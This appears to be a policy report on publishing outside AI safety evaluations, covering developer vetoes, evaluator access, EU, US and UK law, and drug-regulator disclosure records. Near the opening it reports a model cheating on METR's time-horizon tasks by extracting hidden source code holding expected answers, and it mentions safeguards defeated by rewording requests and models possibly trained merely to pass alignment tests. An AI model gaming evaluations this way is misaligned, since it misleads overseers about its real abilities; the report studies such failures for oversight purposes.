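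METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, meaning how long a skilled person would take on software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR published all three figures with OpenAI's approval but considered none of them robust.

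This example weakens the case for rushing out a single number before release and the case for withholding the reasoning, since readers need the reasoning to judge how to count such attempts. Six lines would be of little use to a rival training its own model, and the institute could remove any description of the attack and print the rest.

### The unfavourable judgement

The views differ most on whether to publish the judgement on the risk claim. That judgement is the institute's own work and would give an attacker almost no help, but it could badly embarrass the company.

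An evaluator can explain a verdict like this without revealing how a model works. When METR found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, it criticised a staff survey for its sample size, its framing and how finely its questions distinguished between answers. It also cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. The institute in the invented case could likewise explain that nobody at the company had tried rewording the 40 requests.

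A developer with a veto might still allow this. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have blocked their review or redacted any part of it. METR had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced its more generous terms. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor wording changes and an improvement to its methodology, leaving its conclusions unchanged. On the developer-approval view, however, the public would depend on every company being equally tolerant. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) hopes that outside assessments can build confidence in safety claims, but they will do so only if readers expect to see the unfavourable ones too.

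Under the government view, officials could reasonably want to read the judgement first, in case it reveals an attack. After that check, they would have no obvious security reason to withhold it from the public.

The company might offer a compromise in which the institute publishes its verdict but not its reasons. Cotra (2026) gives grounds for refusing in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that the science of loss-of-control risk is immature and that companies do not make standardised claims that an outsider can cleanly confirm or refute. For example, companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. An evaluator's verdict on such evidence depends heavily on judgement. Readers who know about the 40 plain requests can decide for themselves whether the test was weak, while readers without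 that detail can only choose whether to trust the institute or the company.

### The internal figure

The company has its best claim to secrecy over the speed-up of 1.8, because the institute knows the figure only from the private report. A rival could use it to decide how much to invest in automating its own research. A government might also want to use it for planning while hiding it from foreign competitors.

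Supporters of publication would answer that the figure matters for safety. If research is nearly twice as fast, the company, its evaluators and regulators may have much less time to prepare for the next model. Supporters would publish the figure but withhold the computing and training details behind it.

Outsiders cannot reliably guess this kind of figure. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times for that estimate. It did not surprise him, but he noted that it surprised many others. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If specialists can be that far off, legislators probably need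 the published number.

Rounding the figure could satisfy both sides, but only if the range is narrow. The public would learn most of what it needs to know from "between one and a half and two times". "Less than two times", roughly how Anthropic described its own speed-up in August, would be true of both 1.8 and 1.1.

Another option is to show the evidence to legislators but not to the public. Mowshowitz regretted that Anthropic had redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might stop research from speeding up further, though he accepted the redactions as necessary to get a report at all. He suggested that Congress should see the full version and endorsed a proposal to subpoena the company. This would let someone outside the company check the redactions, but other researchers still could not test METR's reasoning.

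### Four questions that evidence can address

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much a hospital's interest in an early warning should count against a company's interest in secrecy. But the three views also rest on different predictions about what companies, attackers and readers will do, and evidence can address those. Four questions cover most of them:

1. Would companies withhold access if they could not control publication?
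2. How reliable are companies' claims that information is too sensitive to publish?
3. Does publishing a result cause harm in itself?
4. Can evaluators do useful work without a company's consent?

Whether the company would cut off access matters most for the unfavourable judgement. If the institute published it and the company withheld its model's raw reasoning and its private risk report the next year, the public would gain one honest verdict but lose much of the evidence for later ones. If the company would complain but keep cooperating, its veto protects only its reputation. Companies' past responses to critical reports are better evidence of what they would do than their stated intentions.

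Claims of sensitivity matter most for the internal figure and the reasoning excerpt. Outsiders cannot check such a claim without seeing the information, so somebody has to rule on it. EconoTimes reports that under the terms Anthropic announced in October, the company can require redactions only within categories agreed in advance, but it also decides what falls into them. METR (2025) judged an earlier set of Anthropic's redactions justified on balance, which is encouraging but covers only a few cuts by one company. Cases where withheld information later became public would be more informative, because people could see whether it had done the damage its owner predicted.

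Whether the score and the general statement should be published depends partly on how much harm publication would do. Everyone accepts that working attack instructions are dangerous. It is less clear whether an accurate result without such instructions does damage, either by attracting attackers or by causing customers and investors to panic. The government has a stronger case for controlling the timing if such results often do damage, but if they rarely do, the institute should not have to wait for release day.

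An evaluator that could work without the developer's consent would have much less to fear from a veto or a threat to withdraw access. METR occasionally tests models after release without the developer's involvement, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. In the invented case, the institute could do the same from release day. It could discover that the safeguard fails and what wording defeats it. It could also run the hacking tasks, though the score might be lower because the public version refuses more requests. It could assess the company's risk claim only from what the company had published, and it would not have the raw reasoning or the speed-up figure of 1.8. It would also have missed the ten days in which a warning could have delayed the release.

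## Would companies withhold access if they could not control publication?

If an evaluator that works by invitation publishes a harsh report that the company could not block, the company may pick a gentler evaluator next time or stop inviting anyone. The evaluator can soften its report to protect the relationship, but the public then learns less from its access. It can feel this pressure even if the company never makes a threat.

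Suppose a nonprofit tests one company's models every year, expects to continue for five more years, and values each year's report at 10 points of public benefit. This year it has a harsh finding that would add another 20 points if published. If the company responded by ending access, the public would lose 50 points of future reports. The nonprofit therefore does better to drop the finding if it thinks the chance of that response is above 40 per cent. It can only guess at this chance, so it may soften its report even if the company would never retaliate.

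The result changes if the evaluator can still do useful work without the company's cooperation. If it could write reports worth 7 points a year by testing the public version, exclusion would mean a total loss of only 15 points. Publishing the finding would then be the better choice even if exclusion were certain.

### What happened when companies gave up approval

The silent exit and the dropped claims in METR's four-company report fit this reasoning. A commenter on METR's summary of the report concluded that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." But METR's caution is evidence of what METR feared, and it does not show that any of the four companies would have left over a harsher report.

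All four companies joined without a right to approve the report, which is evidence against the threat to withhold access. A month later, however, OpenAI still had that right over METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two reports posed different risks to OpenAI, because the first covered a whole industry and avoided conspicuous comparisons, while the second was about a single product it was selling. A company might accept having no veto over the first kind of report and still insist on one over the second.

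Anthropic's behaviour is more informative. In October, five months after METR critically reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, the company widened METR's access and gave up any veto over METR's conclusions. This is the opposite of what the bargaining problem would predict, although Anthropic is only one company and had publicly promised to accept outside scrutiny.

Companies also face political pressure if they refuse access. On 9 September 2026, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) released a letter to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, citing new reporting and research that suggested the company might have limited the independent audit. Three days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a wider commitment that month by frontier companies to open their training,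 testing and deployment to outsiders.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI soon asked in return for time to fix findings before publication, as part of its seven principles for outside assessors. This is a much weaker demand than a right to approve publication, provided the time is limited.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn a lot from talking with a company's staff, who can tell them which records to ask for and which tests the company distrusts. A dispute in October 2026 raised doubts about how freely staff can speak with evaluators.

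OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR's own investigation. Wang was a programme manager.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Fortune that there was a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but it did not describe the violations or connect them with METR. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quoted the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

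The researchers gave a different account in a four-page letter and in separate posts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him orally that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang wrote that she was told her dismissal was for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had granted her that access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. According to their letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. All three denied leaking concerns to The Information about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model.

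Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. OpenAI may have enforced an ordinary confidentiality rule, and Korbak may have had good reason to think he was following it. Either way, the lack of detail matters because employees who do not know what Korbak did wrong cannot tell which conversations with evaluators are safe, so the cautious choice is to say less than the rules allow.

A company can therefore reduce what an evaluator learns without cancelling an agreement or editing a report. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR, or giving outside auditors "much more limited access and scope". OpenAI did not end that work, but it is harder to rule out that auditors got less access or scope.

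### Fewer vetoes and narrower access

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations to work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. METR would set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI thus invited METR back less than three months after METR published its findings on the Hugging Face attack.

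The publication terms are also looser than those METR accepted in June. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce has editorial control over its report. OpenAI may ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may disclose whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, rule out redactions made "simply because a finding is unfavorable".

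OpenAI kept other forms of control. Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. OpenAI also approves each Transluce staff member who takes part and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI declined, so readers should at least be able to see how its access was limited.

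Apollo's conversations with OpenAI staff now have formal rules too. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if employees who are not on an approved list contact Apollo, its assessors must bring in OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

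The confirmation rule is sensible because a remark over lunch may be wrong or out of date. The list of approved employees is harder to justify on those grounds, because the confirmation rule already stops Apollo from publishing unverified remarks. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI said assessors could ask to speak to people not on the list.

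By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about how much access Apollo would get. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said this mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. He also said he was "disappointed at this attempt to influence decision making" while talks continued.

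Apollo could complain because OpenAI had agreed to let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes. The dispute came before Apollo had published any findings from the pilot, so the narrow scope cannot be punishment for a bad report. It may reflect security concerns or a shortage of staff time. But a company that can no longer block a report has a stronger reason to limit what the evaluator sees.

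On this evidence, large developers under public pressure do not refuse access outright when they lose a veto over publication. They are more likely to grant narrower access than the evaluator needs. An evaluator should therefore negotiate the scope of access and the terms of publication together, and publish both.

### European powers to inspect

If officials have a legal power to inspect, a company can no longer refuse them access to evidence it would prefer to keep private. That power does not determine what the public learns. Bank examiners, for example, keep most of what they find secret. A duty to publish findings is a separate legal measure, and legislators can create either one without the other.

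The European Union has mostly created a legal power to compel access. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can evaluate general-purpose models itself or through appointed experts (Article 92), and it can demand their technical documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance (Article 91). Both powers are now in force, but developers of models that were on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet the underlying duties.

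Article 78 restricts what anyone applying the act may disclose. The Commission and its experts must protect trade secrets, confidential business information and source code, as well as the conduct of investigations and public and national security. But the article does not affect the authorities' power to issue warnings, and its protection of business secrets is subject to the exceptions in EU trade-secrets law, which cover exposing wrongdoing in the public interest.

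The Commission could therefore warn hospitals that a model's safeguards fail, but the act does not require it to publish the result of an evaluation. A journalist could request the result under the EU's general rules on access to documents. The Commission could withhold it to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favoured disclosure. An outside expert appointed by the Commission would have no separate right to publish.

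The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* sets more specific publication duties for developers that sign it. Signing this voluntary text from July 2025 gives them a way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, and Meta refused. Signatories publish summaries of their safety frameworks and of their reports on individual models where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They send the fuller model reports to the EU AI Office.

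The code also requires independent outside evaluation of the riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searched and found no qualified evaluator. The developer chooses the evaluator, and an evaluator that needs to see commercially sensitive information must agree to protect it. When a developer sends an outside evaluator's report to the AI Office, the evaluator keeps control under the code over publishing its own findings, subject to any confidentiality agreement.

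The code protects publication most strongly in its rules on monitoring models after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access for this work, and may not retaliate against them for publishing if the evaluators meet certain conditions. One condition is that evaluators respect the developer's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication by more than 30 business days only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

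This comes close to a notice period with no veto. If the institute in the invented case had been testing a released model under this rule, it could have published its general statement about the safeguard after roughly six weeks, about the time the company needed for a full repair. But the code does not repeat the limit in its rules on commissioned outside evaluations, so an evaluator testing a model before release would still depend on its contract.

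### American duties to publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish information about themselves but doesn't give outsiders a right to test their models. It applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

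These large developers must publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. The developer writes all of this, and does not have to reproduce the evaluators' report or let them publish one. An evaluator's freedom to publish still depends on its access agreement.

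A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. A developer may not redact information just because it is embarrassing, but "trade secret" could still cover a lot, because California's general definition includes information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret.

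In the invented case, the company would have to summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk it had made under its framework, but it could leave out the institute's view that the evidence was weak. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a summary that implied the institute agreed could break the law. The hospital might still learn nothing, because a person using the model to break into one hospital would probably not meet the act's definition of catastrophic risk. That definition requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and its category for cyberattacks covers a model acting without meaningful human oversight.

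SB 53 also bars developers from retaliating against staff responsible for critical safety risks who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Those protected channels do not include outside evaluators such as METR, so an employee who gives METR the same information has to rely on company policy or another law for protection.

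Developers report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and those reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymised, combined summary each year. The public will learn about patterns from it, but probably not which models were involved.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, now closely follows California's approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes with legislators, who enacted them in 2026. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish their own safety frameworks and model reports, with redaction rules much like California's, and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will publish annual reports. The act gives outside evaluators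 no general right to test a model or publish what they find.

### Proposals in Congress and the British debate

Three federal proposals would add powers to inspect. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, describes Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies. None had become law by early December.

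The regulator's records would fall under FOIA unless Congress wrote different rules. Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act would limit disclosure as they do now, though Congress could include a clause in the bill authorising the publication of particular findings. Without such a clause, federal evaluators could gain much better access to models while the public learned little more than it does now.

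Britain has neither power in law. Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in July 2026 that UK AISI already received early access to recent core models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, according to eWeek. This supports the voluntary system on access, but doesn't show what the institute may publish. eWeek also noted that legislators would have to decide whether compulsory tests covered only the underlying model or also an agent with tools, credentials and network access. The institute's count of unsanctioned actions came from tests of agents, so a law limited to the underlying model could miss results like those.

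British legislators would need to settle publication separately. The UK's Freedom of Information Act exempts information that an authority obtained from someone else in confidence. It also exempts information whose release would damage commercial interests, though for this exemption the authority must weigh the public interest in disclosure. As in the United States, a developer could claim to be the source of a score that the institute had measured.

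The business secretary objected to compulsory testing on the grounds that Britain could lose access to foreign technology. This is the bargaining problem on a national scale, because a company that is legally required to accept tests while it sells in a country can still leave. The threat to leave should be less convincing against the EU, where a company would lose far more sales.

The table sets out who could inspect and publish in each place in December 2026.

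| Law or proposal | Who may inspect | Who publishes | What they may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission and its appointed experts | The Commission may issue warnings but has no duty to publish evaluations | Business secrets, source code, investigative and security information |
| EU Code of Practice | Evaluators the developer chooses | The developer publishes summaries; evaluators monitoring released models may publish, normally within 30 business days | Sensitive commercial information and details that weaken safeguards |
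| California's SB 53 | No outsider gains a right to test | The developer; the state publishes combined incident data from 2027 | Trade secrets, security and safety information, with an explanation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No outsider gains a general right to test | The developer; a state office publishes annual reports | Much the same as in California |
| Federal proposals | A regulator in the Commerce Department | The regulator, under FOIA unless Congress decides otherwise | Confidential commercial and classified information, under existing law |
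| Britain's voluntary system | UK AISI, by agreement | UK AISI, on terms it has not published | Depends on the agreement and on freedom-of-information law |

### How to test the threat

The direct test is whether companies take part less often, or less fully, once they lose the right to approve publication. Counting participants would not be enough, because a company could stay in a programme but withhold its unreleased models or its models' raw reasoning. Researchers would also need to record which model versions, documents and staff each evaluator could reach, and for how long.

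Between June and November 2026, OpenAI gave up its veto over publication and let evaluators work on site, which suggests that its willingness to grant access did not depend on approving what they published. But it made the change after the Hugging Face attack, a public promise by its chief executive and a similar offer from Anthropic. Any of these could have pressured it to keep granting access, and that pressure may not last.

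Repeated programmes would provide better evidence. METR planned another industry-wide assessment for late 2026, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027. The threat to withhold access will look weak if the same companies return after unfavourable reports and offer at least as much access, but real if they offer fewer models or return only after asking for approval rights again. METR would also have to name the participants before the work begins, so that no company could withdraw without the public knowing.

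## How reliable are claims of commercial sensitivity? The record in drug regulation

Outsiders can rarely check an AI developer's claim that information is commercially sensitive, but drug regulators can check similar claims from drug companies. They hold large amounts of the companies' private data, have ruled on hundreds of requests to keep parts of it secret, and have sometimes published material that companies fought to withhold.

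### What regulators receive and what they publish

To sell a new drug in the United States, a company must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, including the ones that failed. FDA staff write their own medical and statistical reviews of those results, which the agency posts online when it approves a drug. When the FDA rejects an application, it sends the company a complete response letter, which lists the problems and may suggest how to fix them. For many years the FDA kept these letters secret unless it later approved the drug. Its rules also restricted it from revealing that an unapproved application existed unless that was already public. As a result, the public could rarely read the FDA's reasoning about drugs it had not approved.

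The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the European Union, is more open about failures. It publishes assessment reports on the drugs it recommends and on most applications that it rejects or that companies withdraw. *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals* used these reports to study failed applications from 2021 to 2025. It warns that the reports are a redacted and edited version of what the agency's expert committee discussed.

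The EMA also publishes much of what companies submit. Mondaq reports that after decisions by the European Ombudsman, including one in November 2010, the agency announced that it did not regard trial data as commercially confidential. In 2014 it adopted Policy 0070, under which it releases the clinical part of an application whether or not the application succeeds. EMA's *Clinical data publication* page lists the contents as an overview, a detailed summary, and a report on each study with its protocol, a blank case form and the statistical methods. The policy does not yet cover data on individual patients.

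The first reports appeared in October 2016. The EMA suspended the policy in December 2018 because it was moving from London to Amsterdam, according to the consultancy ProductLife Group. It kept publishing data on Covid-19 products during the suspension. It restarted the policy for drugs with new active substances that its committee assessed from September 2023, and planned to expand it from April 2025.

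### Antidepressant trials that went missing

Companies must report every relevant trial to win approval, so the FDA's reviews are a nearly complete record of the trials they ran. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner and colleagues (2008) used the reviews of 12 antidepressants, covering 74 trials and 12,564 patients, to check the medical journals. They looked for a published article on each trial and compared the published result with the one in the FDA's review.

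The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. It considered the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that Turner's team thought conveyed a positive result, and three were published in line with the FDA's view. A doctor who had read every article would have believed that 94 per cent of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA considered only 51 per cent positive. The drugs also looked 32 per cent more effective in the journals than in the full FDA data.

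A public register of trials would have revealed only part of this. Readers could have seen that 22 results were missing, but the 11 flattering articles would have looked like ordinary successes. Turner's team could identify them because the regulator had analysed the same trials and published its own account. AI evaluators likewise need to be able to publish in their own words, because announcing that a test took place does not protect readers from a flattering summary.

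The study is weaker evidence about claims of commercial sensitivity. Turner's team could not tell whether companies and authors had not submitted the missing results or journals had rejected them. A company can also leave a failed trial unpublished without claiming confidentiality.

Reporting later improved. In a follow-up study, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. All 15 positive trials were published in line with the FDA's findings, as were seven of the 15 negative ones (47 per cent, up from 11 per cent for the older drugs). New rules on registering trials (2005) and reporting their results (2007) had come in between the two groups of drugs. The timing suggests that the rules helped, although the sample is small and covers a single class of drug. But some negative results still went unpublished. The maker of vilazodone ran seven of the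 trials, and journals published the two that succeeded but none of the five that failed.

The FDA's disclosures had gaps too. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* describes a freedom-of-information request for everything the agency could release on six antidepressants. The reviews the FDA sent lacked the average change in patients' symptoms for nine trials, all of which had failed to show a significant benefit. The researchers found figures for four of these trials on a drug company's website.

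Governments spent heavily on stockpiles of oseltamivir, the flu drug sold as Tamiflu, before independent reviewers could examine the full trial reports. Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, began asking the drug's maker, Roche, for the reports in 2009 and did not get them until 2013. In 2014 Cochrane's reviewers concluded that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day, and they found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. Other researchers dispute the finding about hospitals.

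### What companies left out of their announcements

Rejection letters allow a more direct test, because the company has the regulator's reasons in writing and can choose which ones to disclose. In *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (BMJ, 2015), Peter Lurie, then an associate commissioner at the FDA, and five colleagues at the agency compared 61 letters sent between August 2008 and June 2013 with the companies' press releases. They divided each letter into separate statements of what was wrong and looked for the same statements in the press release.

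*FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected* (Gaffney, 2015) reports that the press releases matched 93 of the 687 statements, or 14 per cent. The rate was about the same for statements about whether the drug worked (30 of 191) and whether it was safe (22 of 150). In 32 letters the FDA called for a new safety or efficacy trial, and 19 of the companies mentioned this. Seven letters reported a higher death rate among patients who took the drug, and only one company disclosed it. Companies issued no press release for 18 per cent of the letters, according to BioCentury's *FDA study shows few public disclosures from complete response letters* (2015).

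The figure of 14 per cent probably makes companies look worse than they were. The letters averaged about 11 statements each, too many to expect a short announcement to cover them all. The researchers also worked for the FDA and favoured disclosure, and outsiders could not check how they had classified letters that were still secret. The companies' omission of deaths is much harder to excuse. A rival developing a similar drug might learn something from that information, but so would doctors, investors and volunteers in the rival's trials.

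Companies disclose even less when the FDA refuses to begin a review because an application is too incomplete. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) examined 103 such refusals. The applicants disclosed only 16 of the refusals and only 35 of the 644 reasons the FDA gave for them.

In both studies, the companies were free to publish more than they did. Confidentiality was meant to protect their business secrets, but it also let them decide which of the regulator's criticisms the public heard.

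### How claims fared at the European agency

Before the European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes a clinical report, the company marks the passages it considers commercially confidential and explains why each should stay secret. The EMA accepts a claim only if the information is not already public and its release could undermine the company's legitimate economic interest. EMA's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018) gives the results for the first year, which covered 50 medicines.

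| | Published | With a proposed commercial redaction | With an accepted one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 54 | 28 | 19 |
| Documents | 3,279 | 145 | 48 |
| Separate claims | | 454 | 109 |
| Pages | 1,308,244 | | 134 |

The EMA rejected 345 of the 454 claims, about three-quarters, and could give more than one reason for each rejection. It cited insufficient justification in 216 cases and found that the information was already public in 172, half of all the rejections. A company that claims public information is confidential has probably marked it out of habit, without considering how a rival could use it.

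The 109 accepted claims look much more like real secrets. The most common clinical claims covered details of laboratory methods (24), plans for future development (18) and contracts with suppliers (11). Another 49 concerned the product itself, for example how the company developed it, the quantities of its ingredients or how it was made.

The tiny share of redacted pages is weak evidence about companies' honesty, because most pages of a trial report contain nothing that anyone would call secret, and the policy excludes the most sensitive manufacturing files. The rejection rate is more informative, but the EMA was judging claims under its own flagship policy and had an interest in making that policy look successful. Some claims rejected for lack of justification may also have been sound but badly explained. On the other hand, nearly half of the applications contained no claims, and companies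 would probably make more if they didn't expect the agency to examine them.

Later experience is consistent with this. In *Transparency*, a presentation to drug companies, EMA official Quigley (2023) reported that only seven of 46 Covid-19 applications included commercial claims, and that the EMA accepted some of the claims in three of those seven. Firms may have made few claims because they had learned which would fail, or because they did not want to look secretive about vaccines during a pandemic. Quigley advised firms to explain precisely how disclosure would hurt them and to avoid blacking out whole paragraphs or pages. According to Mondaq, the EMA announced when the policy restarted that it would not accept redactions of that size.

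### The European rulings of January 2020

Two companies asked European judges to set a different starting point. PTC Therapeutics had a conditional authorisation for a medicine, and another drug company asked the EMA for one of the clinical study reports in PTC's application. As cep's *Third party Access to Documents of the EU Medicines Agency* recounts, the EMA consulted PTC and decided to release the report with some redactions. The second case concerned toxicology reports from MSD Animal Health, which makes veterinary medicines. Both companies sued, lost and appealed to the EU's highest court.

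PTC argued that the law should presume all reports of this kind to be confidential, according to the law firm Fieldfisher. The EMA could then have withheld the whole document without checking it for secrets. The court's adviser, Advocate General Hogan, gave PTC some support by recommending that the lower court's judgment be set aside.

The Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed both appeals on 22 January 2020 and found no general presumption of confidentiality. According to the court's *La Cour confirme le droit d’accès aux documents contenus dans le dossier* (2020), a company that objects to disclosure must explain the nature, purpose and scope of the data whose release would harm its commercial interests. The EMA reported that neither company had shown a concrete risk of harm, and that the judges had confirmed transparency as the rule and told agencies to interpret the exceptions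 narrowly.

The rulings still leave room for commercial secrecy, since the EMA had removed parts of PTC's report before agreeing to release it. But when a company merely asserts that a document is sensitive, the agency may publish it. American law had moved in nearly the opposite direction seven months earlier, when the Supreme Court decided in the food-stamp case that companies need not show substantial competitive harm.

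### The FDA starts publishing rejection letters

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters from 2020 to 2024, citing Lurie's study and arguing that companies often misrepresented why it had turned down their drugs. The release changed less than it seemed to, because it covered only drugs that the FDA had since approved. Wicks and Butler (2025) pointed out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* that most of the letters were already in the public approval packages.

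In September 2025, the FDA released 89 letters about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn. The public had never before had access to letters of this kind, according to *Radical Transparency, Act II* (Wicks and Butler, 2025). The FDA also promised to publish new letters promptly after sending them, naming the companies but removing trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

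Unlike the EMA, the FDA decided what to redact and when to publish without asking the company. Fierce Biotech reported that Capricor Therapeutics, whose treatment for a muscle-wasting disease the FDA had rejected, complained that it had received no warning and that the agency had misinterpreted its data. Companies had less protection when the FDA published a document on its own initiative than when someone requested it under FOIA, because the FDA's own rules for such requests give the company notice, a chance to object and a few days to go to court.

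In April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling petitioned the FDA on behalf of an unnamed drug company. It asked for advance notice and, as BioSpace reported, ten days to contest a release. It also argued that the FDA should stop publishing the letters altogether because the releases broke disclosure law and the agency's own regulations. Dickos and Butler (2026), in *CRL Release Update*, summarise the firm's analysis of 127 letters on unapproved drugs, which found that at least 36 revealed previously undisclosed applications. The firm said that the FDA had left substantive information about the application's problems in almost half the letters, and that four letters contained detailed and highly sensitive clinical criticism.

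The firm had a strong incentive to find mistakes, so its list is a rough upper bound on how bad they were. It did not specifically accuse the FDA of releasing a trade secret. It may have offered the four letters only as examples, but they make up about 3 per cent of the total. The complaint about the other letters is largely an objection to the policy itself, because the FDA publishes these letters to tell people what was wrong with the applications.

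Careful editing cannot solve the problem raised by the 36 undisclosed applications, because their existence is itself secret. The FDA has proposed a rule under which it would no longer presume that an application's existence is confidential. Marty Makary, who was the FDA's commissioner until he left the agency in May, also asked Congress in April for explicit authority to publish what the letters contain.

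The FDA stopped posting new letters in April, shortly after the petition, and confirmed the pause in July. Within days it published 14 more, according to Fierce Biotech. Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that it appeared to have stopped again by 12 November. Dickos and Butler had seen no lawsuit by the end of April. They observed that a company would have trouble hiding the existence of its application through a public lawsuit.

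### The industry's case

Drug companies worry that publication will lose them sales abroad. Many countries give the first maker of a drug a period of exclusivity, during which rivals cannot rely on its trial data. If the full reports are online, a rival could try to use them to win approval in a country with weaker protection, without paying for its own trials. EFPIA's *Submission of comments on “External guidance on the procedural aspects”* (2015), written for Europe's drug makers, warned that all the published documents would be "globally available and usable". The EMA makes readers log in and accept terms of use, but it would struggle to enforce those terms against a company abroad. The best evidence for this fear would be a drug that a foreign regulator approved using a rival's published report. EFPIA could not have offered such a case in 2015, because the EMA had not yet published anything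 under the policy.

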